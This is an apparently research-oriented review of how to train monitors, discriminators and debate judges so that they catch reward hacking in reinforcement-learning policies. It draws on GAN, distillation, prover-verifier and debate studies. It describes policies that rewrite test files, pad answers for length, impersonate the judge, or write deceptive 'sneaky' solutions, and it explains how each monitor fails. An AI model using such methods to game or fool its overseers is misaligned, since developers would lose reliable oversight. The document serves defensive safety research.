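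An untrained scoring head is a fixed function of the text, so its scores are likely to favour some outputs consistently, perhaps longer ones, and training will push the policy towards them. Purely random scores would only slow learning, because their updates would cancel out on average. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) omits the division by the standard deviation, as does other recent work. The untrained monitor's advantages would then be 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0, and the well-informed monitor's would be 40 times larger. Omitting the division helps most when a batch mixes informative and uninformative groups. If every group has a tiny spread, optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the size of recent gradients, undo much of the reduction in update size.

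A very confident discriminator also gives the outputs in a group nearly identical scores, and normalising those scores can help if their order is right. A developer therefore can't judge from the spread of the scores whether the overseer is ready, and has to check whether it correctly ranks outputs for the same prompt.

### The argument over holding the discriminator back

Goodfellow (2016) argued in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, although many people had concluded from the vanishing gradient that the discriminator should not get too far ahead. In his view, a GAN works by estimating the ratio between the densities of real and generated data, and only an optimal discriminator gets that ratio right. If the gradient vanishes, he recommended switching to a loss such as $-\log D$. If the discriminator becomes so confident that gradients grow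 too large, he suggested training it to answer 0.9 instead of 1 for real samples. He preferred one update for each network per step and saw no clear benefit from extra discriminator updates.

Two later studies of text generation seem to contradict this advice. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2017) pretrained five discriminators to tell human translations from machine translations, stopping at accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. They trained a Chinese–English translation model against each one, and the model did best with the 80% discriminator and badly with those at either extreme. In *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction*, Raheja and Alikaniotis (2020) repeated the test with seven discriminators between 60% and 90%, and found that 70–75% worked best for correcting grammar. Both teams say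 this is because a weak discriminator gives poor guidance and a strong one penalises everything the generator tries.

The reward formulas offer a more specific explanation. In the translation study, a sampled sentence earned

$$0.7\,(D - 0.5) + 0.3\,Q$$

where $Q$ measures its overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 1. A near-perfect discriminator gives every machine translation a $D$ close to 0. The reward is then at most −0.05, even for a sentence that matches the human translation word for word, so training discourages everything the model samples. Subtracting the average reward of a group, as GRPO does, would remove this constant penalty. Raheja and Alikaniotis did subtract a running average, but their reward was $-\log(1-D)$, which is almost flat when $D$ is near 0.

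Neither study tested its strongest discriminators with a different reward. The results show that a very accurate discriminator can do harm under these two reward formulas, and Goodfellow's argument predicts this result in the grammar study. Accuracies of 80% and 70–75% are therefore poor targets for other systems. They would also be strange targets for a monitor, since stopping at 80% accuracy deliberately leaves mistakes for the policy to exploit.

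A monitor can be too strict for the policy to learn from. If the policy cheats in every attempt at a problem and the monitor catches them all, every attempt gets the same penalty and the group's advantages are zero. The developer can fix this without weakening the monitor by using easier problems or providing examples of honest solutions, so that some attempts are honest and earn a higher reward.

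### From accuracy to relative speed

Wasserstein GANs, introduced in 2017, removed much of the reason to stop training the discriminator early. Weng illustrates this with two distributions, one spread along a vertical line at $x = 0$ and the other along a parallel line at $x = \theta$. When the discriminator is optimal, the original GAN loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. For these lines, the divergence is $\log 2$ whenever $\theta$ is not zero, so the loss does not change as the generator moves closer. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other.

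To estimate this distance, a Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score $f$ and trains it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)]$$

The score must not change too steeply between nearby samples. The original method enforces this crudely, by clamping every weight to a small range such as −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. A better-trained $f$ gives the generator a better direction to follow, so the standard recipe trains $f$ for five steps per generator step. Developers no longer had to find the accuracy at which to stop training the discriminator, but they had to train it enough to keep up with the generator.

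Learning rates matter here as much as step counts. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed the two-time-scale update rule, which gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates, and proved that training with it converges to a local equilibrium under certain assumptions. One discriminator step at a high learning rate can change the network as much as several steps at a low one. An update ratio copied from another project is therefore of little use without that project's learning rates and batch sizes.

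Even evenly matched players may never settle, as another of Weng's examples shows. One player adjusts $x$ to lower $xy$, and the other adjusts $y$ to lower $-xy$. If both move at once with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

When two players take simultaneous gradient steps on $xy$, one minimizing it and the other maximizing it, they spiral away from the equilibrium at zero. With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from it doubles about every 139 steps. If they take turns, the distance stops growing but they keep circling. A policy and monitor could circle in a similar way, with the policy giving up one hack when the monitor learns to catch it, switching to another, and returning to the first once the monitor no longer catches it. No update ratio is sure to prevent this, so several recent methods keep old outputs and mix them into the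 monitor's training data.

### Warm-up in generative adversarial distillation

The clearest test of warm-up in current language models comes from Microsoft Research. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat when they could see only its text. The standard approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Their method, generative adversarial distillation, adds a discriminator that compares the student's answer to each prompt with the teacher's. The discriminator is a copy of the student with a scoring head, and it learns to minimise

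$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $D$ is now an unbounded score. The student receives $D(y_{\text{student}})$ as its reward and trains with GRPO in groups of eight answers. Each batch brings one update for the student and one for the discriminator.

The student and the discriminator both warm up during the first of three passes through the 200,000 training prompts. The discriminator trains alone for ten steps, then the student learns to copy the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Adversarial training takes the other two passes. To see what each warm-up contributed, the researchers removed one at a time when training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4o scored this student's answers to held-out prompts from the same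 collection of chatbot conversations as the training prompts, and from three other sets.

| Training | Held-out prompts | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial, with both warm-ups | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The student had already spent one pass learning from the teacher, while the discriminator started from the original Qwen model and gave little useful feedback. Removing the student's warm-up hurt performance less, especially on the other sets. Chi and colleagues attribute this second drop to answers so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could separate them easily. When training a monitor, the equivalent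 would be to fine-tune the policy on honest solutions first, so that the monitor has to learn more than crude differences.

These gaps are only one or two points, although the teacher scored just 51.7 on the held-out prompts. In each experiment, the researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long, so every figure includes some luck. The order of the results is plausible, but the experiment compares a full warm-up with none, so it doesn't show whether a tenth of the warm-up would have done as well.

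Replacing the comparison loss with the usual real-or-fake classification loss lowered a 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.9, about as much as the 7B student lost without its own warm-up. Goodfellow's advice to look at the loss before adjusting the balance still seems sound.

Chi and colleagues also report that a discriminator of the same size as the student worked best. Giving the 3B student a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, and giving the 7B student a 14B one lowered it from 50.8 to 50.5. They see this as evidence that the two models should be balanced, but they tested only larger discriminators, and the second difference is very small. A larger discriminator also cannot start as a copy of the student, so the comparison changes starting weights as well as size. These results give a developer little reason to avoid a larger monitor, which has to recognise bad behaviour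 and gains nothing from being evenly matched with the model it monitors.

### Frozen and updated overseers

A long warm-up does not remove the need for later updates. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two full passes, then used the frozen discriminator as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for GPT-5-Chat. When the discriminator kept learning, the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking for the rest of the run.

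However, the updated discriminator did not stop all drift. The 7B student's answers grew from an average of 345 tokens before training to 414 afterwards, moving further from the teacher's average. Models acting as judges often prefer longer answers, so some of the improvement in GPT-4o's scores may come from length.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of preparation and updating more fully in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. They trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics with a 1.5B discriminator from the same family. The discriminator read the reasoning in slices of about 320 tokens and judged whether each was sound. The reasoning model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for the share of slices that passed. The discriminator was first fine-tuned for 500 steps on judgements from a stronger model, and the two models then trained together for 400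 steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an untuned, frozen critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a tuned, frozen discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a tuned discriminator that keeps learning | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The untuned critic added almost nothing. Tuning it raised the AIME 2024 score by 1.9 points, and joint training added another 2.7. The critic also switched to judging slices when it was tuned, so the extra training doesn't account for all of the 1.9 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 2.7 points is less than one question, but the setups rank in the same order on AIME 2025.

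During joint training, the discriminator earned reward for telling the model's slices from reference slices and for verdicts that matched whether the final answer was correct. Using only one of these rewards gave lower scores on AIME 2024 (60.2 and 59.4) than using both. The correctness reward matters for a monitor because an overseer that learns only from interacting with the policy could drift towards approving everything, which Liu and colleagues name as a risk of joint training.

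Damani and colleagues tested an updated discriminator directly against reward hacking. Their 3B policy had to combine a few integers to reach a target number, and it returned both its solution and the file that tested it. Since the training reward came from running the returned test file, the policy could cheat by rewriting the test. The discriminator learned to distinguish the policy's files from 15,000 demonstrations by o4-mini, 10% of which also cheated. The reward was the discriminator's probability $D$ if the solution passed the test and zero if it failed.

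Ordinary reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations ended with hacking rates above 96%, even with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. With the discriminator, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Hacking began to spread around step 30 but soon fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the policy's outputs. This would be useful in a monitor, but it depends on mostly honest demonstrations, because hacks would not help the discriminator identify the policy's outputs if they were equally common in the demonstrations.

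Their schedule has several parts:

- The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the policy's first update.
- It trains only on policy outputs that pass the test, because its score has no effect on the others.
- Half of those outputs are recent, and half are a random sample of all earlier ones, so that it doesn't forget old tricks.
- It skips an update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher.

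The last part returns to holding the discriminator back, possibly because of the choice of reward. When $D$ itself is the reward, its slope with respect to the logit is $D(1-D)$, which is again about 0.001 when $D = 0.001$. Damani and colleagues chose this reward because it stays between 0 and 1. They used the 80% threshold in every experiment, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

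Some frozen monitors last longer than the one in the distillation experiment. The HACKTRACE detector stayed accurate while its policy changed, whereas the judges tested by Wong and colleagues lost much of their accuracy. A frozen monitor should last longer when every version of a hack leaves the same clear trace, such as an overwritten test file, than when the policy can vary its methods or exploit the monitor's bias toward certain writing styles.

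### Choosing an update ratio

Published ratios range from one overseer update for every five policy updates to five for every one. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a policy that accompanies a live musician by predicting chords. Its discriminator received one update for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it stayed fixed until the policy had caught up enough for the discriminator's score to be informative. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses several discriminator updates per policy step, arguing that a single update leaves the discriminator under-trained, with a noisy reward that the policy can hack. It also keeps a store of earlier outputs and limits extreme rewards.

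| Task | Overseer updates per policy update | Reward given to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Images, Wasserstein GAN | 5 | Unbounded score |
| Reasoning from demonstrations | Several | Score based on the logit, with limits |
| Distillation from GPT-5-Chat | 1 | Unbounded score, normalised by group |
| Translation | 1, after stopping pretraining near 80% accuracy | $D - 0.5$, plus overlap with a human translation |
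| Coding and stories with demonstrations | At most 1, and none at 80% accuracy or above | $D$, if the output passes the test |
| Live music | 1 for every 5 at first, then only when the policy has caught up | $-\log(1-D)$ |

The systems that restrict the discriminator's training mostly use rewards that flatten as $D$ approaches 0, while those that let it train ahead use unbounded or logit-based scores. This pattern fits the gradient calculation, though six systems with different tasks cannot prove that the reward explains the ratio. A developer who finds that a better monitor makes training worse should check the reward formula before restricting the monitor's training.

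Unlike a discriminator, a monitor doesn't get its labels automatically, so labelling will often limit its update ratio before computation does. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the policy wrote 256 outputs at each of 400 steps, so labelling everything would have taken 102,400 labels. A developer with a slow labelling method can label only a small sample and will have to update the monitor in rounds. Training the monitor for many more steps on the same few labels risks overfitting and adds no information about the policy's latest behaviour.

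Training in alternating rounds can still work if the developer pauses the policy's updates until the monitor recovers. In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the discriminator's accuracy dropped after each generator update, then recovered and improved further during its next round of training. With such pauses, the monitor's measured accuracy determines the update ratio.

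### Training a critic first, or ignoring it at first

In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of handling an unprepared overseer, in this case a value critic. They used PPO to train a 3B model to play two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps, while the policy's gradients were large and its success rate was unstable. One remedy was to train the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update. The other was to update the policy from the start but replace the critic's predictions with the batch's average reward for the first 50 steps in one game and 25 in the other. Both made learning faster and steadier. The second takes less computation because the policy doesn't have to generate 200 batches without learning from them.

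Their main method, explained variance policy optimisation (EVPO), repeats this choice throughout training. Suppose the reward is $G = V + \epsilon$, where $V$ is the true value of a situation and $\epsilon$ is chance, and the critic predicts $V + \delta$. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's error $\delta$, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across situations, and $R$ the variance due to chance. If $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are independent, the explained variance is

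$$EV = 1 - \frac{R + P_A}{R + P_B} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than its target values. EVPO therefore uses the critic as the baseline when the measured explained variance is positive, and the average reward otherwise.

EVPO had a higher best success rate than both PPO and GRPO on all four tasks. It reached 60.4% on Sokoban, against 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO, and 41.6% on mathematics problems, against 37.3% and 37.9%. Moving the switching point from zero to ±0.1 or further made results worse. On most tasks, EVPO used the critic more often as training went on, but on FrozenLake it began using the critic less around step 80, when the policy stopped improving. A single warm-up at the start would not have adjusted for that change.

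The proof that EVPO never has a noisier baseline than the better of PPO and GRPO assumes that the developer knows the true explained variance. In practice, EVPO estimates it from a small batch, so it can switch to the noisier baseline. Pan and colleagues do not bound this error, and argue from tests of different switching points that zero works well.

A developer can safely ignore a value critic while it warms up, because the true reward still reaches the policy. Ignoring a monitor is riskier, because the policy then trains on the reward that the monitor was supposed to correct. In *Steering RL Training*, the policy found its loophole within 80 to 100 steps, so even a short delay in using the monitor could give reward hacking time to become established.

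Phasing in the monitor's penalty has a similar problem. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a successful hack earned about 1.95 more reward than an average honest attempt. If a monitor's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 0.8, the penalty must exceed 2.44 to give honest attempts the higher expected reward. If the penalty rose steadily from 0 to its full value of 3, hacking would still have the higher expected reward for the first 81% of the increase. It is safer to finish the warm-up while the policy is fixed and then apply the full penalty from the first policy update.

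### When to end the warm-up

The successful warm-ups described here lasted 20 steps, 200 steps, 500 steps and a full pass through 200,000 prompts. None of these numbers is a sensible default for another monitor, so the developer should decide by measured performance:

1. Keep the policy fixed and label a fresh sample of its outputs. Add known hacks from other sources if the policy rarely produces any.
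2. Calculate the monitor's recall minus its false-positive rate. The low end of the margin of error should be above the level at which honest work pays better than hacking.
3. Take problems for which the sample has both honest and dishonest attempts, and check that the monitor usually ranks the honest ones higher.
4. Continue until performance levels off, then confirm the result on a second fresh sample.
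5. Repeat the measurement during policy training. If the monitor falls below the required level, pause the policy and train the monitor until it recovers.

The second step requires a lot of labelled data because of the margin of error. With a full penalty of 3 in the coding environment, the required difference is 0.65. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of hacks and flags 5% of honest solutions, a difference of 0.70. With 100 labelled hacks and 300 honest solutions, the low end of a one-sided 95% margin is about 0.63, so the developer can't yet confirm that the monitor is ready. That would take about 250 labelled hacks.

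Frequent checks also make a lucky pass more likely. A monitor whose true performance is exactly at the required level has a 5% chance of passing any one check, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent checks. The second sample in step 4 is meant to catch lucky passes.

A more serious weakness is that every measurement before training describes a policy that hasn't yet adapted. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar early scores but different results. The rule can show that a monitor isn't ready, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is ready. The checks during training matter more than the one that ends the warm-up.

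A monitor can also pass an accuracy test by relying on superficial features. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's outputs swung between long and short as it adapted. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. A developer can check for such shortcuts by matching the honest and dishonest examples for length and style before measuring accuracy.

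The developer also cannot track a monitor's progress by its average score. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a discriminator against samples from the current policy, warns against treating the discriminator's score as a calibrated, policy-independent measure of quality. The scale shifts with every update, so a rising average may mean that the policy has improved or that the monitor has become more lenient. Scoring the same labelled outputs after each update helps distinguish the two.

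Some monitors will never reach the required level. In Wu and colleagues' image experiments, an undersized critic still led to collapse after 40,000 warm-up updates. If a monitor's performance levels off too low and better labels don't help, a longer warm-up wastes time. The developer then needs either a more capable monitor or a way to get reliable oversight from one that stays weaker than the policy.

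## Oversight by models that stay weaker

If training cannot bring the monitor up to the required level, the developer can make its task easier. One way is to reward the policy for writing solutions that a weaker model can check. Another is to have a second strong model point out flaws, so that the monitor only has to decide whether each flaw is real. Both methods give a strong model an incentive to exploit the monitor's mistakes, so how well they work depends heavily on how the developer sets up the rewards.

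### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a strong but untrusted model, the prover, tries to persuade a weaker, trusted model, the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) adapted the idea from complexity theory. In one of its tasks, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that it does. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier learns to look there, which is easier than searching the whole image.

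A verifier needs to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

Whether training leads to both properties depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose half of all claims are true, the verifier cannot judge them unaided, and the prover's penalty for each claim is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the verifier gives to "true". If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to interpret its messages. A prover whose messages reveal the truth then gets a $p$ near 0 on false claims, and a very large penalty. A prover whose messages reveal nothing gets $p = 1/2$ every time, for a penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. No other strategy beats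 this, because the verifier's probabilities average one half and $-\log$ is convex:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}[p] = \log 2$$

If the prover commits first, it does best by sending nothing useful, which Anil and colleagues call the "flood-the-zone" failure. If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule of accepting only evidence it can check, and the prover then does best by supplying that evidence whenever it exists. They proved that when the verifier moves first and sees the problem only afterwards, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. A verifier that saw the problem first could commit to the right answer without learning to check anything. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover.

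A policy trained against a fixed monitor is in the prover's position, because it adapts to a rule the developer has already set. The monitor should therefore work on the policy's best response as well as its current outputs. On two algorithmic tasks, verifiers trained against self-interested provers still worked after the researchers froze the verifiers and optimised the prover's messages directly to persuade them. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

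### A verifier a thousand times smaller

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the game at OpenAI with GPT-4-family language models and grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were less accurate than they were on solutions from before training.

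Their alternative, checkability training, runs in rounds:

1. Reset the verifier to its starting weights.
2. Train it to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
3. Reset the prover to its starting weights.
4. Train the prover with reinforcement learning against the verifier, which now stays fixed. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful, by writing a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or sneaky, by writing an incorrect one that does.
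5. Add the new solutions to the mixture and start the next round.

The verifier gets the same amount of training in every round, on the same number of solutions per problem. Only the source of the solutions changes, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the reason is its training data. A developer could maintain a monitor the same way, by retraining it from its original weights on a growing archive of labelled hacks.

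The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is incorrect} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the sneaky role, the first two cases swap. The prover loses 1 point for any unconvincing solution, correct or not, so the reward puts persuasion ahead of correctness. The researchers also tried a reward that put the assigned role first, with a fixed penalty for any helpful solution that was wrong and any sneaky one that was right, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which role had written a solution without checking whether it was correct. With this reward, a tiny classifier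 could tell the two roles apart throughout training, whereas with the original reward it could do so by the end of the first round but was close to chance in the last.

Wang's small critic may have relied on similar shortcuts. A verifier trained on correctness can fall back on them whenever style predicts the label.

The researchers then varied the size of the verifier, measured by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's:

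| Verifier's compute | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of the prover's | Unstable training, with weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Accuracy improves, and the sneaky prover takes longer to fool the verifier in each round |
| Equal to the prover's | Accurate but hard-to-read provers, and a verifier that does not become more robust |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions at all. They think the sneaky prover could more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes when the two models were the same size, which fits the evidence that similar models make correlated errors. But they say poor hyperparameters could explain both failures, since they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the verifier at 1/1,000 and reused it for the other sizes.

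This is weak evidence for choosing a small monitor. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained new provers purely to attack each verifier. After the first round, none fooled the 1/100 verifier within 8,000 training steps, but the 1/1,000 verifier remained exploitable for several more rounds.

To see whether the solutions also became easier for people to judge, the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, again allowing 45 seconds per solution. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original prover's, and many more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions became harder to judge, but that result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected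 it.

The problems were easy and all had known answers, which the method needs to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. A developer with a coding model can get such labels from hidden tests, but these only show whether the code works. The sneaky prover may be the more useful product for a monitor, because it generates subtle, labelled examples of bad work that a policy rarely produces on its own.

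### Separating the answer from the explanation

A helpful prover trained for checkability solves fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that in that experiment the prover solved about 60% of problems and the correctness-only model about 80%. They tried to remove the gap by splitting the prover in two. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator then learns to rewrite each solution so that a verifier can check it, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A second, "sneaky" translator argues for a wrong answer, and is shown the correct one so that it can avoid it.

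The solver and translators were based on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier on Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the solver's accuracy was 57.0% and that of the translated solutions was 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its score. That seems likely, since it lost much more accuracy than the prover in the original experiment.

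The method removes almost all of the accuracy loss, but there is little evidence that it improves legibility. Kim and Lee report only that the translations became shorter and more structured, and did not test them on people. A translation also has to preserve only the solver's answer, not how the solver reached it, so a monitor that looks for cheating would still have to read the original work.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

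Debate helps a weak judge by using a second strong model to find the flaws. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If their values differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and otherwise it began in the second. Ten such questions narrow it down to a single step, which the judge can check directly.

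Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a much more general result in their 2018 proposal. A judge limited to fast computations can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, if a single strong model presents the evidence. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if two optimal debaters argue before it. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP and contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

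*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The argument moves to one step in that function, then to a library it calls, and finally to the installed version of that library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

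The assumption that debaters are optimal is a strong one. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw in an argument. The prover divides its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way. Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 99%. The prover can't reliably gain by disputing any of them, yet if the subclaims are treated as independent, these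 probabilities imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right.

The same arithmetic can make a correct argument fail, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable if its conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability that affected their main theorem. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not require stability, so the protocol errs by rejecting good work, which is the safer mistake for a monitor.

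The protocol may be harder to make work in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version with reinforcement learning and a language model, for long-context tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Hidden evidence or greater skill

The most encouraging early results came from experiments in which the judges lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. In this set-up, a debater can help just by finding the right passage, and debate helps less when the judge can read the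 story too.

The 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues support this reading, since debate brought little benefit when the judge was a weaker model with the same information. However, when the strong model could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, where a single model argues without an opponent. This advantage does not depend on hidden text.

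In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem and defended it. In the debate version, a critic also stated whether it agreed and argued its case. The researchers measured how well the judge identified correct and incorrect solutions using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes.

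| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

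Elasky and colleagues found that the gain from adding a critic depends on whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and on whether the judge checks what the critic says. The difference in their solving ability does not predict the gain. In the two pairs without a significant gain, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying solutions. The judges also did less checking when they had a critic, and summarised its disagreement instead of verifying it.

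Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Monitors need this kind of improvement. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique per solution would have been enough.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions may partly reflect how capable the models are overall. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a follow-up that added mathematics, gives a simpler condition, that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability. Other experiments have found that debate succeeds less often as the Elo gap between overseer and overseen model widens. A developer can check both of the original conditions on a few hundred labelled outputs before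 running a critic on every output.

### Training the debaters

A critic that helps oversee a finished model might stop helping once training rewards both the critic and the model for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this with the frozen Gemini judge that the policy had learned to exploit. The policy now played two roles, solving a mathematics problem as Alice and critiquing the solution as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, $r$, and Bob's was $1 - r$.

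Without Bob, the policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed about the same throughout training, and the policy kept its peak accuracy instead of losing it.

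Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% without Bob to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on true answers. The steadier accuracy matters more, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

These results depended on a word limit for Bob. Without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers believe that players in debate training will learn to hack the judge by default unless the developer restricts them. Bob also had to keep learning, since preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic.

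To test a weaker judge, they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge sooner, even with Bob. Letting Alice reply to the critique undid much of the damage and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The extra turn had not helped the normal judge, just as rebuttals had not helped the judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

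Training against the weakened judge improved the solutions but did not make the debate honest. Bob often invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. A monitor that also has to explain its verdicts to people could not safely pass these arguments on.

### Training the judge

Most debate experiments keep the judge fixed, but some train it first. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training both debaters and judges. Kirchner and colleagues credit that work with making the judges more accurate, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites it as failing to show a significant gain from training models to debate. Both can be right if the improvement came from training the judge.

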